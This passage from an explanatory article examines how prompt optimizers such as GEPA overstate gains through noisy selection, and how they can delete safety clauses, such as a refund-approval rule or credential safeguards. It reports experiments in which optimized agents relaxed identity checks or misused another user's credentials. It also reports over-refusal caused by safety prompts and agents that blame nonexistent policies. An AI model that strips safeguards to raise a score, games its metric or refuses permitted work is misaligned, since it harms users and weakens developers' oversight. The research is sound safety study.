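A larger validation set gave GEPA a far more accurate score but no better prompt, because validation and search draw on the same budget of calls. After 2,250 calls, GEPA had a pool of 91 prompts when it used 16 validation items, but only 9 when it used 256. On these tasks, choosing less accurately from many prompts worked about as well as choosing more accurately from a few. In the 1,000-call runs on TREC with 16 items, the best of the twelve prompts that Hu and Tang checked in each run had a held-out accuracy 4.9 points above that of the prompt GEPA returned. This difference is probably a little too high, since it comes from picking the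 best of twelve noisy scores. With 256 items, the difference was 0.2 points.

MIPROv2 doesn't face this trade-off in the same way. In these runs it wrote 16 instructions in advance, almost the same ones for both set sizes, and then ran 24 trials, each on the full validation set. The larger set therefore improved the choice among candidates without reducing the search, though it required sixteen times as much evaluation. On TREC the held-out gain doubled, with an improvement in all five runs. On Banking77 the candidates hardly differed, so choosing between them more accurately could add little.

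The formula for the expected overstatement predicts how these errors change with the number of items and candidates, but its predictions are too low for GEPA. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. This is probably because GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which prompts to revise, so luck affects the pool of candidates before the final choice. These figures do not apply to the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they measured those gains on test sets that the optimizer did not use.

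### Ties, sampled answers and model judges

When 16 items are each marked right or wrong, only 17 different scores are possible, so ties are common. In three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score. MIPROv2 keeps the first one it scored, which in these runs was the starting prompt. With another tie-breaking rule, it could have returned a rewrite that scored no better than the starting prompt. If one of the tied prompts has the refund clause and another lacks it, whether the optimizer keeps the clause depends on the order in which it scored them.

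Variation in a model's answers adds to the noise. It probably adds more for an agent that samples its output and works through many steps than for the Qwen models in these experiments, which did not sample. The formula implies a larger overstatement when this noise differs between candidates, but Hu and Tang did not test agents.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, optimized an agent that searches a fixed collection of news documents and writes a report with citations. Other language models rate whether each cited page is relevant and supports the claim, and a wrong answer makes the whole score zero. GEPA revised the agent's two system prompts using 24 training tasks and chose among seven versions using 24 validation tasks. The 500 test tasks shared no topics with either group.

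On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen version raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202, but raised the test score only from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079. Two more runs differed only in random seed. One gained 0.290 on validation and 0.130 on test, and the other gained 0.147 and 0.112. Across the three runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by about 0.035 to 0.16, so a developer can't measure the overstatement once and subtract it from later results.

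Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstated gain to the small validation set and the noisy judges. Memorization is an unlikely cause, even though nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The validation tasks had no topics in common with the training tasks, so the list could hardly have raised validation scores. It didn't help even on the 24 training questions, where the gain was 0.090, about the same as on the test tasks.

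They did not check this with a larger validation set, but a rough calculation gives an error of about the right size. On the test tasks, the difference between the two prompts' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32 per task. If half of this variance is specific to each candidate, as in the Qwen runs, choosing the best of seven equally good versions on 24 tasks would overstate the gain by about 0.06. The starting prompt also scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks. Together these account for about 0.09 of the 0.123 error in the first run, and chance could easily explain the rest.

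The number of tasks matters more in this calculation than the judges. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of a small sample when deciding whether a page supports a claim. Lumer and colleagues also tried scoring everything three times and combining the results. The overstatement was 0.049 with repetition and 0.043 without it, averaged over two runs each. Repeated scoring reduces the effect of a judge's inconsistency, but the agent still faces the same 24 tasks, which may happen to suit one prompt. The overstatement was 0.071 when the judges used only three levels instead of a finer scale. Two runs per condition are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences.

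### Studies that found little overfitting

In 2023, OPRO's developers reported that accuracy on the items used to score instructions was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy on Big-Bench Hard. The gap could be much smaller on GSM8K, where the scoring set was larger. The instruction "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3% on the GSM8K test set, 1.9 points below its score on the scoring items. The developers argued that the gap mattered little, because the ranking is still right if every instruction's score is too high by a similar amount. In a separate experiment, they found that accuracy on held-out validation items rose and fell with accuracy on the scoring items, so they left a validation set out of the default setup.

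The argument holds for error that all candidates share but not for error specific to each candidate, and it doesn't justify using the winner's score to measure progress.

Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) reported no real overfitting in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*. Their optimizer shows a model several of the best and worst prompts so far and asks for a new one that follows the pattern of the best. On two tasks with held-out validation items, training accuracy was similar to or lower than validation accuracy, and the two had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.55.

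A year later, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, looked for overfitting under conditions that should have encouraged it. They ran an optimizer for 100 steps on the same 30 training questions, five times on each of three datasets. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. The optimizer also failed to learn deliberately wrong answers, even when every pass repeated them.

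These results are compatible with the large overstatements in GEPA. Both studies tracked accuracy from step to step, which tests whether prompts tend to overfit their training items. A winner's curse can occur without such overfitting. A correlation of about 0.5 also means that luck can still have a large effect on which prompt scores highest. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the prompt with the best training score had a win rate of only 53% against the last prompt the optimizer wrote.

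Selection can still find better prompts. Melcer and colleagues tested this on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. Picking the best of five rewrites on validation questions led to higher test accuracy than accepting every rewrite unchecked (p = 0.0014). With only one rewrite per step, checking it on validation questions made no detectable difference. The benefit seems to have come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, and less from blocking bad ones. More candidates also inflate the winning score more, so adding them can improve the prompt while making its score less accurate.

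### Gains that survived held-out testing

Some reported gains do disappear. Hu and Tang cite two other audits from 2026. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found that evolved harnesses don't consistently do better than using the same budget for extra computation when the agent runs. *Phantom Gains* found that measured improvements from self-training can be artifacts of the evaluation. But a prompt with an inflated score may still be much better than the one before it. GEPA's measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, twice the real gain of 19 points.

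Giummarra and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized prompts for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They tested the optimized prompts on 250 and 500 held-out items. The table gives the results of all eight runs, in points.

| Model and task | Optimizer | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
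| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | GEPA | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | GEPA | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | GEPA | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 (kept the original) | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 15.6 | −3.2 |

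The GEPA rows use the composite score, except for the held-out gain of 7.6, which is in accuracy. The fifth row therefore doesn't show that GEPA understated its gain. The SkillOpt rows use accuracy for MATH-500 and word overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA.

Both GEPA runs on MATH-500 improved held-out accuracy, from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek (p = 0.0047) and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen (p = 0.0002). Both improvements remained significant after correction for eight comparisons. The skill with the largest measured gain in the table, 15.6 points on 100 selection items, made the model worse.

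For the DeepSeek runs, Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce. They took the item-by-item differences between the chosen prompt and the original, subtracted the average gain, and flipped signs at random to simulate as many candidates as the optimizer had scored. They kept the largest gain from each simulation. For GEPA on MATH-500, 95% of these simulated gains were below 4.9 points, and the measured gain was 6.0. For SkillOpt on the same task, the measured gain was also 6.0, but half of the simulated gains were above 6.2. Both HotpotQA gains were smaller than the typical simulated gain. Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 held up on new items. Four runs can't validate a threshold, and Giummarra and colleagues offer the simulation only as a diagnostic.

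A real gain on held-out items is an improvement in whatever the score measures. The DeepSeek prompt from GEPA fixed 18 of the 250 test problems and broke 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its output limit under the original prompt without giving a readable answer. In the other six, its original answer was right but in the wrong format. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics, though users would still benefit from complete answers.

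Melcer and colleagues describe a less benign example from Web of Lies. One optimized prompt did particularly well on the test set because it told the model never to settle for "unknown", on the grounds that every puzzle has a definite answer. Some of the puzzles can't be resolved, but the model gave up too often and "unknown" was rarely correct, so the false instruction raised accuracy. Testing on held-out items can't reveal a bad rule if the rule also raises the score on those items.

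A real gain for a whole prompt also doesn't mean that each of its changes helped. The research agent's winning prompt contained both useful rules, such as putting the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim, and the long list of memorized answers. Lumer and colleagues removed the list and tested the remaining rules on 100 held-out tasks. The original prompt scored 0.684, the rules alone 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767. The difference between the last two was within the noise, so the list, which was nearly half of the prompt's text, made no detectable contribution. GEPA had kept it because it arrived in the same rewrites as the useful rules.

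## How a chance gain is credited to a deleted safety clause

A safety clause can disappear for the same reason that the memorized answers stayed, because the optimizer accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole. In the shoe shop, the full sequence would be:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt and leaves out the refund clause, on purpose or while tidying the text.
2. None of the 50 selection requests depends on the clause, so leaving it out is a neutral edit.
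3. By chance, the assistant resolves more of the 50 requests with the rewrite than with the incumbent.
4. The optimizer accepts the whole rewrite, including the omission.
5. The optimizer's records now pair a higher score with a prompt that lacks the clause, and the model that writes the next candidates takes this as a sign that such clauses hurt.
6. Later scores give neither the optimizer nor the developer a reason to put the clause back.

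Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, tested several of these steps together. They deleted written safeguards from an agent's instructions and recorded whether the optimizer kept the deletions. No published experiment appears to cover the whole sequence. The claim that a lucky score produces a false lesson is inferred from how optimizers store and reuse results.

### Where deletions come from

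A model may remove a clause deliberately, for example because it was told to make the prompt cheaper and the clause adds a step for the agent. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evolutionary optimizers can eliminate any safety text in a prompt through selection if that raises the task score, but it does not measure how often this happens. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds because luck can raise the measured score even when the deletion has no effect.

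Other deletions are by-products of summarizing. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ACE in October 2025, describe two ways this happens. The first is brevity bias, the tendency of optimizers to drift toward short, general prompts. In earlier work they cite, optimizers for a test-writing task kept producing nearly identical instructions, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", that omitted domain-specific details.

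Context collapse is more sudden. It can occur when a model has to rewrite a long text in full and returns a short summary instead. In one case study, an agent had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and was 66.7% accurate. One rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

A selection step would probably have rejected that rewrite, since accuracy fell by almost 10 points. It is much less likely to reject a rewrite that drops one sentence the score doesn't depend on. If a rewrite of a GSM8K prompt omits the required answer format, the scoring program may fail to read correct answers, which lowers the score. But omitting the refund clause from the shop's prompt doesn't affect how well the assistant answers questions about sizes.

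In a study by So and colleagues, how often a model's proposed edits weakened a safeguard depended on the kind of edit requested. None of the 40 proposals weakened one when the model could only add tips, but 8 of 50 did when it rewrote the full text, as GEPA does. The count was 11 of 50 for a consolidation step in the style of ACE and 12 of 50 when the researchers asked for a cheaper harness. Another model judged which proposals weakened a safeguard. The researchers checked three flagged proposals of each kind by hand and confirmed one for full rewrites, two for consolidation and all three for the cheaper harness, so the figure for full rewrites is probably too high.

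However, many optimizers make prompts longer. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that solves command-line tasks. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of optimization and 195 after a second, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks. They were comparing GEPA with their own company's optimizer, but there is little risk of bias in a line count. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), GEPA lengthened the instructions for a model that reviews tool calls, from 358 tokens to 1,599. In Xu's experiment, the harness grew from 49 lines to 524.

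These figures are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that GEPA favours brevity. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) also say that GEPA favours brevity, but they find the opposite bias in methods like ACE, which keep adding text. Brevity bias is therefore a poor general explanation for why a clause goes missing. But a longer prompt may still have lost a clause, since GEPA can add a hundred lines and drop one, and a prompt that starts with five lines has few clauses to drop.

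### The odds that a neutral deletion wins

A neutral edit can still change individual answers. Removing the refund clause changes the text before every conversation, and a small change in wording can make a borderline answer about a late parcel succeed or fail. Suppose again that 10% of requests are discordant. If the true effect is zero, each request has a 5% chance of succeeding only with the rewrite and a 5% chance of succeeding only with the incumbent.

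On 50 requests, the two prompts tie about 18% of the time. Greedy acceptance rejects ties, and the remaining cases split evenly, so

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1 - P(\text{tie})}{2} \approx \frac{1 - 0.18}{2} = 0.41.$$

When the rewrite wins, it leads by 2.1 requests on average, which appears in the log as a gain of 4.3 points. The normal approximation gives only 3.6 points because it allows gains of less than one request.

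The same calculation works when the clause affects the task:

| True effect of deleting the clause | Chance that the deletion wins | Average gain in the log when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points (the clause helps) | 25% | 3.7 points |
| 0 | 41% | 4.3 points |
| +2 points (the clause has a cost) | 59% | 5.0 points |

A developer who sees one accepted deletion and a gain of 4 points can't tell these cases apart. The deletion is only about 1.4 times as likely to win if the clause lowers the score by 2 points as if it has no effect. In the first row, the log shows a gain of almost 4 points for an edit that makes the assistant worse at its job, even before counting any refunds it then issues without approval.

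So and colleagues measured the same effect by comparing repeated runs of identical harnesses on batches of 40 tasks. Greedy acceptance would have accepted the "new" version 40% of the time because the agent's answers varied between runs.

*PACE* (2026) reports that between 30% and 100% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept brought no improvement, or did harm, on a much larger pool of problems. The larger pool still gives only an estimate, so some of these edits may have helped a little.

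These odds apply to a single candidate. When an optimizer scores several candidates per round, the one without the clause also has to beat the others. If one of four equally good candidates lacks the clause, it will win about a quarter of the rounds that produce a new incumbent.

Deleting a real customer-service rule may have little effect. So and colleagues removed the sentences on verifying identity and confirming changes from the policy of a simulated retail assistant, and the agent's task reward and violation rate changed by at most 5 points. Without the confirmation sentence, the agent still asked before all 136 changes it made to customers' data. The confirmation rule had no visible effect because this model already behaved that way, but a developer who later switches to another model may need it.

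### Repeated proposals

Each new rewrite without the clause is another chance to beat the incumbent by luck. If the shop's optimizer tests each one on 50 new requests, the chance that at least one of $m$ rewrites beats the incumbent is $1 - 0.59^m$, which is 65% for two rewrites and 93% for five. Even if the clause raises the task score by 2 points, the chance after five rewrites is 76%.

A similar projection by So and colleagues uses acceptance rates estimated for their agent. In each generation, the optimizer considers deleting one of four overlapping safeguards. Under greedy acceptance, the agent has a 63% chance of losing adequate protection by generation 8 and is practically certain to lose it by generation 32. The projection assumes that acceptance rates stay the same throughout the run.

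Most optimizers reuse their selection items, so their attempts are not fully independent. Proposing exactly the same deletion again gives the same result, apart from variation in the model's answers. Rewrites with different wording add some new randomness, but they must all beat the same incumbent score on the same requests.

A simple case shows the size of this effect. An incumbent competes with five rewrites, all six prompts are equally good and equally similar to one another, and ties are ignored. If each comparison uses new requests, every rewrite has an even chance of beating the incumbent, and at least one does so 97% of the time. If every comparison uses the same 50 requests, each prompt has only one score and is equally likely to have the highest, so the incumbent survives one time in six and the clause is lost 83% of the time.

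Hu and Tang describe a lock-in effect, in which an inflated score makes the incumbent prompt harder to replace. This helps preserve the safety clause if the incumbent contains it, but makes the clause harder to restore if it has already been deleted.

### How the deletion gets the credit

An optimizer that keeps no record of past scores can drop a safety clause because a prompt without it happened to score higher, but it can't use that result to guide later edits. Many optimizers do keep a record. OPRO's meta-prompt lists the 20 best instructions with their scores. Ye and colleagues' system keeps a folder of earlier skills, the texts they produced, and their training and validation scores. An agent searches this folder for patterns of success and failure before it writes the next skill.

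Such a record can make one lucky result look like several. Suppose a rewrite without the refund clause gets the top score by chance, and the optimizer derives its next candidates from it. Soon most of the high-scoring prompts on the list lack the clause. They look like independent evidence that short prompts without refund rules work well, but they lack the clause because they were all derived from the same rewrite. A model asked to continue the pattern may therefore leave the clause out.

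A model's written notes can record the false cause. In Xu's experiment, the model keeps notes on its own edits. After reading the latest run records, it lists the changes that seem to have helped, revises conclusions that now seem wrong and plans further edits. The next version of the agent receives these notes. Each iteration uses new tasks, so a score can rise because the new batch is easier, and the model may credit the rise to an edit. It can correct this mistake in later notes.

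ACE counts how often the model marks each instruction on its list as helpful or harmful while solving tasks. These counts are a better basis for credit than a single score for the whole prompt. But a refund clause that no task triggers would get no helpful marks, no matter how much harm it would prevent in use. ACE also removes items that are close in meaning to others, so it could treat two overlapping safeguards as duplicates and remove one.

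It is unknown whether models draw such conclusions about safety clauses. In So and colleagues' deletion experiments, software chose which safeguard to delete next, so a lucky score couldn't influence the choice.

### Luck, bundled edits and real costs

A higher logged score for a prompt without the safety clause has three possible explanations. The gain may be luck, it may come from another change in the same rewrite, or the clause may lower performance on the task, for example by making the agent use steps for checks.

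Bundled edits are likely wherever a model rewrites a prompt in full. Suppose a rewrite of the shop's prompt omits the refund clause and also tells the assistant to give the expected delivery date in every reply. If the new instruction truly adds 4 points and the omission has no effect on the score, the rewrite beats the original about three times in four. The gain is real, and testing on new requests will confirm it, but the shop could have had all of it while keeping the clause.

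When an optimized prompt scores higher, a change in output format is often a more likely cause than the deletion of a safety clause. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* reports 72 optimization runs with Claude Haiku, using six methods on four tasks, and 49% of them scored worse than the model did without optimization. On one task, however, all six methods raised the score, by up to 6.8 points. According to the analysis, optimization works only when the task has an output structure that a prompt can exploit.

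Two tests on new items separate the explanations:

| Source of the measured gain | Result for the rewrite as a whole | Result after restoring only the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gain disappears | No change |
| Another change in the rewrite | The gain remains | No change |
| A real clause cost | The gain remains | The score falls |

The entries describe what happens on average, and a small test can easily miss a difference of a point or two. The causes can also occur together, since a rewrite may contain a useful instruction while part of its lead still comes from luck. Lumer and colleagues ran a similar test on their research agent by removing the memorized answers and keeping the other rules. By default, optimizers compare only whole prompts, so it isn't possible to tell from their logs how much each sentence contributed.

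Some tools check the content of an edit before applying it. *POaaS* (2026), a service that improves prompts for small models on users' own devices, rejects edits that remove explicit constraints. Such a check stops an otherwise useful edit from also deleting a safety clause. A ban on all deletions would go too far, because some deletions improve the prompt. One experiment in *PACE* began with a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available.

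### Why the clause seldom returns

If the refund clause is neutral, adding it back is neutral too, and a rewrite that restores it would win 41% of the time on new requests. The score therefore doesn't favour deletion over restoration, but the proposing model is more likely to delete the clause than to restore it, because only restoring it requires knowing that the shop wants a supervisor to approve refunds. Once the clause is gone from the prompt, the model may have no way to learn this, and it won't infer it from failures on questions about parcels.

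A suitable failure could lead to a safeguard being restored. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the example of a note that tells an agent to retry with a shorter plan. After repeated failures show that the agent lacks consent for actions on outside accounts, the agent could change the note to require confirmation first. For this to happen in the shop, the data would need to include a refund request, and the score would need to count an unapproved refund as a failure. Some systems undo an edit when performance drops, but the survey notes that such checks do not by themselves establish that safety properties survive.

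Reusing the same selection items makes the clause even harder to restore. If the winning rewrite differed from the old prompt only by the missing clause, putting the clause back recreates the old prompt, which has already lost on these 50 requests and will normally lose again by the same margin. A differently worded prompt with the clause has a better chance. If it is as good as the other two and ties are ignored, it beats the lucky winner one time in three, compared with one in two on new requests. In Hu and Tang's runs, about 14% of the late candidates were small real improvements, with a held-out effect between 0 and 1.8 points, but almost none of them beat the incumbent.

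Some optimizers keep the old text. GEPA keeps earlier prompts in its pool and can revise one that still has the clause, and the system of Ye and colleagues stores earlier versions in its folder. A developer can also compare the final prompt with the original. The clause can be recovered in these cases, but only if somebody notices that it is missing.

### Experiments with deleted safeguards

In their main experiments, So and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent had notes with login details, and in some tasks these included another user's working credentials, which it did not need. Four written safeguards addressed the risk that the agent would use them. Each note had a label naming its owner, and the agent had instructions to compare noted credentials with the user's own, to check the account after logging in, and not to act for anyone else.

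In each generation, the software proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard. It then ran the agent with and without that safeguard on a new batch of 40 tasks, about four of which contained another user's credentials. Under greedy acceptance, the software counted only completed tasks and kept 48% of the deletions. After at most eight generations, five of six runs had lost adequate protection, and four of those five had no safeguards left.

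The apparent benefit did not carry over to new tasks. On the two pools that supplied the batches, the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks was 10 and 12 percentage points higher without any safeguards than with all four. On tasks that the optimizer had never used, it completed 35% without them and 40% with them. Each of these last two rates comes from 40 runs, so a small real benefit is still possible.

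Luck explains most of the accepted deletions, but perhaps not all. When the remaining safeguards still protected the agent, greedy acceptance kept 15 of 24 deletions (63%), compared with an expected 36% for edits that changed nothing. The difference came from small gains on the batch tasks, according to So and colleagues. They settled on noise as the main explanation only after an earlier prediction that the deletions would truly improve performance failed to replicate.

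In a second environment, an agent clears old files from a simulated computer service. One version is closer to the shop's single refund clause than a prompt with overlapping safeguards would be, because exactly one safeguard blocked each type of dangerous request. Greedy acceptance lost adequate protection in all six runs of this version. Deleting a safeguard caused harm on only one type of request, and a batch with about four dangerous requests often contained none of that type.

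The software planted all of these deletions, so the acceptance rates don't show how often an ordinary optimizer would lose a clause. In a smaller set of runs, a language model wrote its own edits after being told to make the harness cheaper, and the optimizers accepted ten edits to the safety text. These edits gained an average of 9.5 points on the selection batches. When So and colleagues re-tested them on new tasks, the average gain was 7.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 16.3), though they had predicted at most 3.

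Seven of the ten edits relaxed a check. These seven gained 11.4 points on the selection batches and 8.2 on new tasks, so most of that gain was real. The exception was an edit that told the agent to skip repeated identity checks. Its measured gain was 15 points, but it scored 10 points below its parent on the new tasks. Each re-test used only 20 tasks, run twice, so this reversal could be partly due to chance.

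Some of the real gain may have come from other changes bundled into the same edits. Several of the edits that relaxed a check also reorganized how the agent logged in. The three edits that changed the safety text without relaxing anything gained 5.8 points on average. Because So and colleagues did not restore the relaxed checks one at a time inside the new versions, the results don't show how much of the 8.2 points came from weaker checks.

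GEPA lost no clauses in three runs of the unmodified software, and the final prompts contained the credential rules word for word. It proposed 45 rewrites of those rules and kept seven. Only two of the 45 relaxed a check, and it kept neither. This is weak evidence that GEPA protects safety text, because it kept only 18% of all its edits. At that rate, it would reject both relaxations by chance about two times in three.

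Two of these final prompts nevertheless became less safe because of something GEPA added. It had rewritten the template for the notes so that it told the agent to log in with the stored credentials. The original model still followed the credential rules, but a weaker model misused another user's credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one prompt and 5 of 40 with the other. With the original instructions, it did so in none of 80 runs. A developer who only checked whether the clause was still in the prompt would have missed this.

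Testing directly whether a model learns this false lesson would need a different design. Researchers could show the same proposing model two histories that differ only in whether a neutral deletion of a safety clause happened to win, then count how many of its next rewrites omit other safety clauses. If the lucky history led to more omissions, that would provide the missing evidence.

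## Whether a safety clause really lowers task performance

In So and colleagues' experiments, the seven edits that relaxed a check still gained about 8 points on new tasks, so luck can't explain every gain that comes with a weaker safeguard. A clause lowers task performance if the prompt's true performance is worse with the clause than without it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the shop's assistant truly resolves 72% of requests without the refund clause and 70% with it, the clause lowers performance by 2 points.

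When the shop's score counts only requests resolved without human help, part of the drop comes from the clause working as intended. If 3% of all requests should end in a refund, the clause can lower this score by 3 points however good the assistant is. Rewording the clause won't prevent that, but changing the score would, for example by counting a refund handed to a supervisor as a success.

The rest of the drop in performance comes from side effects. The assistant may refuse harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a question about how long refunds take. It may spend steps on checks and questions, or give up too early. It may also do unrelated work slightly worse because the prompt contains one more rule.

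### Interference from added constraints

The best evidence that a rule can hurt unrelated work comes from *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (January 2026). Qi, Peng and colleagues gave 21 models problems in mathematics, coding and multi-hop questions, whose answers each depend on several facts. They kept the problems that a model solved and derived constraints that its correct answer already met. For instance, if the model had used two linear equations, a constraint could tell it to do so. Then they added five such constraints, on length, keywords, style, method and structure, and ran the model again.

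Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems a second time, and 85.0% of the multi-hop questions. Many models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved only 64.9% to 82.3% of theirs again. The lowest score on code was 38.2%.

These figures exaggerate the harm, for a reason closely related to the winner's curse. Qi and colleagues counted only problems that the model had already solved, so their figures leave out any wrong answers that a constraint corrected. Some of the original correct answers were also borderline, and any change to the text could have made them wrong. A control experiment with six models gives an idea of how often this happened. Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. The models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of these problems after rewording, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints. The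 average difference of about 5 percentage points is a better estimate of the five constraints' effect.

The smaller models kept 77% to 85% of their solutions with one constraint, depending on its type, and about 73% with five, so a single constraint caused much of the loss. In some failures the reasoning went wrong, and in others the model found the solution but got the format wrong or left something out. The models also gave more attention (the weights a model assigns to parts of its input) to the constraint text when they failed. This correlation doesn't settle whether the constraints distracted them.

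None of these constraints was a safety clause, and all of them applied to every answer. The refund clause is irrelevant to most conversations, so it may well interfere less with task performance.

Security instructions for coding agents are closer to real safety clauses. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that extra security guidance consistently lowered the share of solutions that worked and slightly raised the number that were both correct and secure. That share fell most when the agent first had to list the weaknesses it should guard against, an average of 7.2 per task. The paper suggests that agents concentrate on security and overlook functional requirements or edge cases.

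### Refusals of harmless requests

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) tested three models on 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three context lengths. When the researchers added a system prompt asking the model to consider potential harm before responding, complete refusals rose from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b. For GPT-4.1 they fell from 3.3% to 1.7%, but that drop, from 10 refusals to 5 in 300 responses, could easily be chance.

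A much longer safety prompt had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-27B. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) replaced "You are a helpful assistant" with detailed instructions for supportive refusals in areas such as self-harm and violence. The model was tested on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe requests that look dangerous with similarly worded unsafe ones. Refusals of the safe requests rose from 12.4% to 24.0%, and refusals of the unsafe ones from 63.0% to 78.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed about the same, but accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, fell by 5 points. How much a safety prompt lowers performance therefore depends on the task.

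Both refusal tests consist of borderline requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic. If 5% of the shop's requests are harmless questions about refunds, and the clause makes the assistant refuse an additional 11% of them, overall task performance falls by about half a percentage point.

A rise in both kinds of refusal could mean that the model has become more cautious without becoming any better at recognizing harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

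$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means a lower threshold for refusing, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

In this November 2026 study, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness and in three wordings. The kind of prompt affected the threshold for refusing much more than the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, $d'$ (the effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were 0.286 and 0.080). Making prompts more explicit and adding a default for unclear cases, such as refusing when in doubt, lowered the average threshold from 0.506 to 0.363 with no reliable change in $d'$. A model with average values would then refuse 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of harmless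 ones instead of 4.6%.

The same formulas fit the Qwen results well. The refusal rates that Barmina and colleagues measured give a $d'$ of 1.49 with the plain prompt and 1.50 with the safety prompt, while $c$ falls from 0.41 to −0.04. By this measure, the model got no better at telling the requests apart, and the lower threshold accounts for all the extra refusals. Deleting the safety prompt to remove the extra false refusals would also remove the extra correct ones.

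The November study warrants caution. The three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, and a human rater agreed with the automatic labels on 72 of 105 responses. Its prompts also dealt with whole requests, whereas the refund clause restricts one action and still lets the assistant discuss refunds.

When a prompt contains a safety clause, agents sometimes blame a policy for a failure that has another cause. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) had agents look up business records with tools that returned empty or broken data. With a neutral prompt, the agents blamed a nonexistent policy in 1 of 396 responses. After Singh added a line about privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380, mostly when asked for medical records. The agents had no usable records with either prompt, so the added line didn't cause the failures. But a developer, or a model that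 reads the transcripts to improve the prompt, could mistake the line for the cause.

### Permission to stop

Checks and early stops can make an agent safer with little loss of helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out important details. A clause allowed the agent to quit, and required it to do so if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On average, the clause raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, as rated by another model on a scale from 0 to 3.

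The models averaged together differed widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness fell by less than 0.02. GPT-4o quit 58%, and its helpfulness fell by 0.31.

Bonagiri and colleagues chose tasks where acting was risky, and most of the models had a helpfulness score of about 1 or less without the clause, so quitting reduced their helpfulness only slightly. An assistant that quit 72% of the shop's routine requests would be useless. The result supports stopping in ambiguous, high-stakes situations, but it is weak evidence of how much the same clause would lower performance in everyday work.

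What the score counts can even change the sign of the cost. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, worked on 48 tasks in five sessions each. One prompt asked it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure:

| Share of code that was | Prompt about function | Prompt about function and security | Difference |
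|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 94.2% | 88.8% | −5.4 points |
| Secure | 87.1% | 91.2% | +4.1 points |
| Both | 86.7% | 87.9% | +1.2 points |

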